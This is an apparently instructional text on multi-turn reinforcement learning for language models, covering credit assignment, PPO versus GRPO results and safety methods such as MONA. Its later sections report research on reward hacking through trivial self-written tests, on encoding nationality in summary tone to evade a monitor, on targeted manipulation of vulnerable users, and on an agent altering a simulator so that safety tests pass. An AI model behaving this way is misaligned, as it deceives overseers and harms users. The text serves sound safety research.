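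$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mathcal{D}(q_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(q_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid s_2) \cdots \pi(a_N \mid s_N)$$

With $N = 1$, this is the contextual bandit again.

The token-level MDP had transitions too, but they only appended the token that the policy had just chosen, with probability 1. Here, someone else writes part of the new text. The difference shows up in the gradient. The factors $P$ don't contain the model's parameters, so they disappear when we differentiate the logarithm:

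$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\pi(\tau) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

Training software therefore masks incoming messages. The model reads them as context, but their tokens add nothing to the update. Without the mask, a successful episode would also train the model to predict the tool's output, as if the model had written it.

The gradient still accounts for how replies affect later messages. If a certain reply tends to bring back useful information, episodes that contain it earn more reward, and training makes that reply more likely. The program needs samples from $P$ but not a formula for it. These samples can come from a software environment, a simulated user or a real user. A program can usually restart a software environment and try again from the same point, which it can't do with a real user.

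### Information the model can't see

The history often leaves out important information about the environment. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the policy can't see the full state. In TextWorld, a text adventure game they use as one of their environments, the hidden state describes the whole game world, but a player who types "go south" sees only a short description, such as one saying that they are in front of a garden. The policy has to choose its next command based on the task and the history of commands and observations.

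In a conversation, the hidden state includes what the user wants and already knows. A question from the model can be valuable because the user's answer reveals part of this state, even though the question solves nothing by itself. The one-step problem leaves out this value because the episode ends before the user answers.

### Answering at once or asking first

Suppose a user reports that an app has stopped syncing, and the fix depends on which version they have. If the model answers at once, it has to guess the version, and its answer scores 0.6 on average. Asking for the version scores only 0.2 because it doesn't fix the problem, but once the user replies, the model can give an answer that scores 0.95.

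| What the reward measures | Answer at once | Ask first | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reply | 0.6 | 0.2 | Answer |
| The average reply | 0.6 | 0.575 | Answer |
| The final answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | Ask |
| The sum over replies | 0.6 | 1.15 | Ask |

Single-turn training uses the first row. If the reference policy is equally likely to answer or ask, the best policy with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 asks only 1.8% of the time. If the reward is instead the score of the final answer, the best policy asks 97% of the time.

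But a conversation-level reward needs careful design. Averaging the scores over replies still favours answering at once. Adding them favours asking first, but it also rewards padding, since a second, pointless question worth 0.2 would raise the total to 1.35. The total depends on the reward model's zero point, which human comparisons don't determine.

The right choice also depends on how often users reply to a question. If a conversation is worth 0 when the user leaves without an answer, asking is better only if more than 63% of users reply.

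*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes a related problem with emotional conversations. Preference labels from a single session favour responses that feel supportive at that moment, often through agreement or validation, over those that cause some discomfort now but help later. The paper also notes that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals. A longer horizon is therefore useful only if the final measurement is a good one. For example, rewarding a model when users come back the next day also extends the horizon, but it could favour dependence over well-being.

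### Why the exact solution no longer applies to whole conversations

In the one-step problem, the best penalised policy multiplies each completion's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A policy can't generally reweight whole conversations this way, because it controls only part of each one.

Suppose half of users reply to the clarifying question, which leads to a reward of 0.95, and the other half leave, which gives a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, multiplying each conversation's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalizing would raise the share of users who reply from 50% to 87%. No policy can do this, because users decide whether to reply after the model has asked the question.

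The actual best policy uses the average value of what follows each reply:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $V^*$ is its value under the best policy, including future penalties. Solving for the total reward of an episode gives

$$R(\tau) = V^*(s_1) + \beta \sum_n \log \frac{\pi^*(a_n \mid s_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_n \mid s_n)} + \sum_n \Big(V^*(s_{n+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{n+1})]\Big)$$

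The last sum measures how much better or worse the incoming messages were than expected. It's zero when the model writes all the text, as in the token-level MDP. In a conversation it differs between episodes, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two of them. Applying DPO's formula directly to whole conversations would therefore credit or blame the model's replies for luck in the user's messages.

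### Training on conversations and tools

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) presents an early method that learns from preferences between two whole conversations instead of two replies. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores individual replies but first simulates how the conversation would continue, so the score includes a reply's effect on later turns. In the app example, the clarifying question would then score close to 0.95 if the simulated user behaves like a real one.

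Much of the later work trains agents that use tools, for which software can supply both the replies and the final reward. The simplest approach applies GRPO to whole attempts at a task, so every token in every turn of an attempt receives the same advantage.

Li and colleagues found this approach unstable. They trained small Qwen models on WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a description, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some moves can't be undone. They compared GRPO with two versions of PPO: the usual one, which estimates a value after every token, and Turn-PPO, which estimates one value per turn, just before the model replies, and gives the whole reply a single advantage.

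| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The numbers are average rewards. The WebShop differences between the two versions of PPO are small enough that chance could explain them, but the Sokoban differences are larger. Li and colleagues tried to keep GRPO from collapsing on WebShop by removing the division by the standard deviation, dropping the KL penalty and using more varied tasks in each batch. The last change delayed the collapse, but none prevented it.

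They blame the use of the same advantage for every turn and the high variance of GRPO's estimates. Variance is probably the more basic problem, because equal credit gives the right update on average, as the soup example showed, but needs more samples. In a multi-turn task, the samples also vary because the environment responds differently to each attempt.

Discounting becomes practical again when each step is a whole message. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its weight, whereas if each step is a token, a reward 2,000 tokens away keeps about two billionths. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Turn-PPO worked best with $\gamma$ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, while the token-level version needed both to be 1.

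### Value networks become useful again

Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO, which needs no value network, beat PPO in one-step RLHF. Wang and Ammanabrolu got the opposite result in TextWorld. The table shows success rates in percent for short quests (two rooms, three objects and four steps) and long ones (four rooms, six objects and eight steps).

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
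|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short | 15 | 18 | 51 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, long | 1 | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short | 65 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, long | 28 | 36 | 47 | 72 |

PPO's lead is largest where the model seldom succeeds at first, so all the attempts in a group often fail. Even then, a value network can learn from other tasks which situations are promising. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that PPO and GRPO significantly outperform RLOO, but their results support this only for PPO. GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of the four settings and beat it by only two points in the fourth, where both scored close to zero.

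Another experiment, on a different set of TextWorld tasks, varied how often rewards arrive. PPO's success rate was 41% with a reward only at the end, 29% with a reward about every three steps, and 58% with one at almost every step. RLOO's success rate rose from 35% with a reward only at the end to 55% with either of the more frequent schedules. More frequent rewards therefore helped in three of the four comparisons.

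The effect was larger in SWE-Gym, where an agent repairs real software. GRPO training with a reward for passing the complete test suite raised Qwen3-8B only from 4% to 4.2%, while a reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. The evaluation covered just 25 tasks, and it measured test pass rates, which favours the second reward because that reward trains for the same quantity. The 22% result came with 40 tool calls per episode. With ten, the trained agent reached 3%, no better than before training.

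PPO's value network uses a lot of memory. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the policy estimate values itself, without a separate network. It reserves two tokens that the model never writes and uses the difference between their logits, just before a reply, as the estimate of the state's value. The method needs one attempt per task instead of a group. It calculates an advantage for each turn and applies it to every token in that turn's reply.

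On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the method reached a 96.1% success rate with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 95.8% for PPO and 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, the rates were 83.6%, 82.3% and 66.1%. Each figure is an average over three runs, so the method and PPO are about equal. But the method reduced peak memory by 15% to 36% and the time per training step by about 23% across the settings measured.

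Group methods can also do well if they assign credit more finely. In the same comparison, one such method, GraphGPO, reached 95.3% on ALFWorld and 80.3% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO's weakness on these tasks therefore seems to come more from giving every turn the same credit than from comparing groups of attempts.

### One reward for the whole trajectory

Many agents still train with a single reward for the entire episode. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, in which automatic tests check the final state of the environment and give the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then treats the whole episode like one completion in a bandit problem, except that some of its text comes from the environment.

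When most attempts in a group fail, Su and colleagues have a separate language model read the failed attempts and a reference solution and write a short hint. The agent then tries again with the hint in its context, and GRPO trains the agent on the new attempts. This raised average scores by a relative 7% to 58% over plain GRPO on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks for agents that write code, even though the agents had no hints during testing.

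Their analysis also shows that some turns can matter much more than others. They measured how much the hint raised the probability of each action in successful attempts at tasks that the original model couldn't solve. In 78% of these attempts, only one turn accounted for 20% or more of the total effect, and no attempt had more than three such turns. The reward nevertheless reinforced every turn equally. Su and colleagues argue that this helps the training carry over to attempts without hints, because the agent could have chosen most of the reinforced actions unaided.

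### What a longer horizon rewards

If training rewards a clarifying question for the answer it makes possible, it can also reward a harmful first step for what that step allows later. One-step training avoids this because the reward can't depend on anything that happens after the reply. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this property as the basis for a safety method.

A multi-step reward hack is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. In one experiment, a model first writes test cases for a programming problem, and a language model scores whether they are valid and correct but not whether they are thorough. The first model then writes the program and earns a reward for passing those tests.

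Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1 in the first step. In the second, the program scores 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because their total is 2, compared with 1.6 for thorough ones. If training optimises each step separately, both kinds of test earn 1, so training doesn't favour trivial ones.

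Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary and step-by-step reinforcement learning, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests, such as sets in which every correct output was the same. It earned a high training reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With step-by-step training, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

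In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. Changing the nationality in an application made this model's decisions much less accurate, but had no such effect on the model that optimised one step at a time.

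A theorem in the paper describes the difference in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. An agent choosing an action has control incentives over all later states and rewards under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only over the present state and reward under one-step optimisation.

### Foresight from the rater

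One-step optimisation alone would never ask the clarifying question. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adds a second reward for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r_{\text{now}}(s, a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s, a)$$

If an overseer expects the question about the app version to lead to a better answer and gives it an approval reward of 0.7, the question's total reward is 0.9, which is higher than the 0.6 for an immediate answer with no approval reward. The model learns to ask because a person can see why asking helps, and it gets no extra credit for effects that nobody foresaw.

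The approval must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and rewarding the summary according to the resulting decision. Although training still optimised one step at a time, the model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. A similar problem can arise in methods that score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. These methods can reward clarifying questions, but they can also reward replies that manipulate the simulated user.

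MONA rules out good plans along with bad ones when the overseer can't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still find and correct most reward hacking. MONA also can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as sycophancy or hard-coding the expected test outputs. A model might still follow a harmful plan that it learned elsewhere, because MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning adds.

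The protection also depends on what counts as a step. GRPO may treat a 40-call episode as a single completion, which makes its formula look like a bandit's, but the training still has a long horizon because the first call gets credit for everything it makes possible.

### Users as part of the environment

A short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation that raises the reward immediately. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to them, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

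The bandit objective helps explain why a policy can learn to manipulate users even when only 2% of them are vulnerable. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but manipulating only vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. If the text shows which users are vulnerable, training rewards the policy for manipulating only them. A developer who watches only the average would hardly notice the change.

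### Rewarding outcomes instead of actions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a more extreme case. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, however the agent produced them, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between one-step and multi-step problems, but rating one reply is closer to judging an action, and rewarding how an episode ends is closer to judging an outcome.

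In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Anyone who spots this plan can change the reward to rule it out, but there are too many possible plans to list beforehand.

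Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about the true reward a proxy reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to remain safe:

$$I(r^*; r_\phi) \geq \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v_{\text{safe}}) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(v_0)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $r_\phi$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. $\text{Bern}(v)$ is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $v$. The safety threshold is $v_{\text{safe}}$, and $v_0$ is roughly the true reward from skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to the intended one. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried is $p_{\text{att}}$.

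With $v_{\text{safe}}$ = 0.5 and $v_0$ = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so specifying the proxy would take over two million comparisons. The divergence is divided by $p_{\text{att}}$ because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to rank a great many of them correctly.

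The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. Real reward models generalise, which is why they are useful. A second theorem allows the proxy to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain enormous, depending on how many groups there are and how easily an agent can reach them. The theorem also concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with frozen parameters isn't explicitly doing that when people use it.

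They also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. If a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to a harmless starting policy, some proxy rewards that contain very little information still improve the true outcome. This supports using such penalties, but the proof doesn't show how strong a penalty a given agent needs.

### Influence across rounds of training

As with InstructGPT, developers often take new prompts from people who used earlier models, and they may use those people's ratings too. The model can therefore shape its own future training data, but no gradient passes from one round of training back to the previous one, so neither round rewards the model for planning ahead.

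For example, suppose half of a model's users like it to agree with them, and 90% of them return after each round, compared with 60% of the others. If nobody new joins, the users who like agreement make up 77% of the total after three rounds. Training on their ratings then makes the model agree more, which may drive away more of the others.

A developer's choice between model versions can add an incentive to influence users' later behaviour, even if every training run is strictly one-step. For example, a developer might train several versions in each round and keep the one that brings the most users back. Product goals such as retention, which *Position* mentions, could have this effect without anyone designing a long-horizon reward.

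Repeated rounds are also one of the main remedies for a faulty reward model. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy reward continually as the agent acts, so that people can correct it when they see new behaviour. But this also lets the agent's behaviour influence the people making the corrections. Developers can reduce this influence by keeping some prompts fixed between rounds and collecting some ratings from people who haven't used the model. However, fixed prompts gradually become less like what users ask, and outside raters may not know what those users need.
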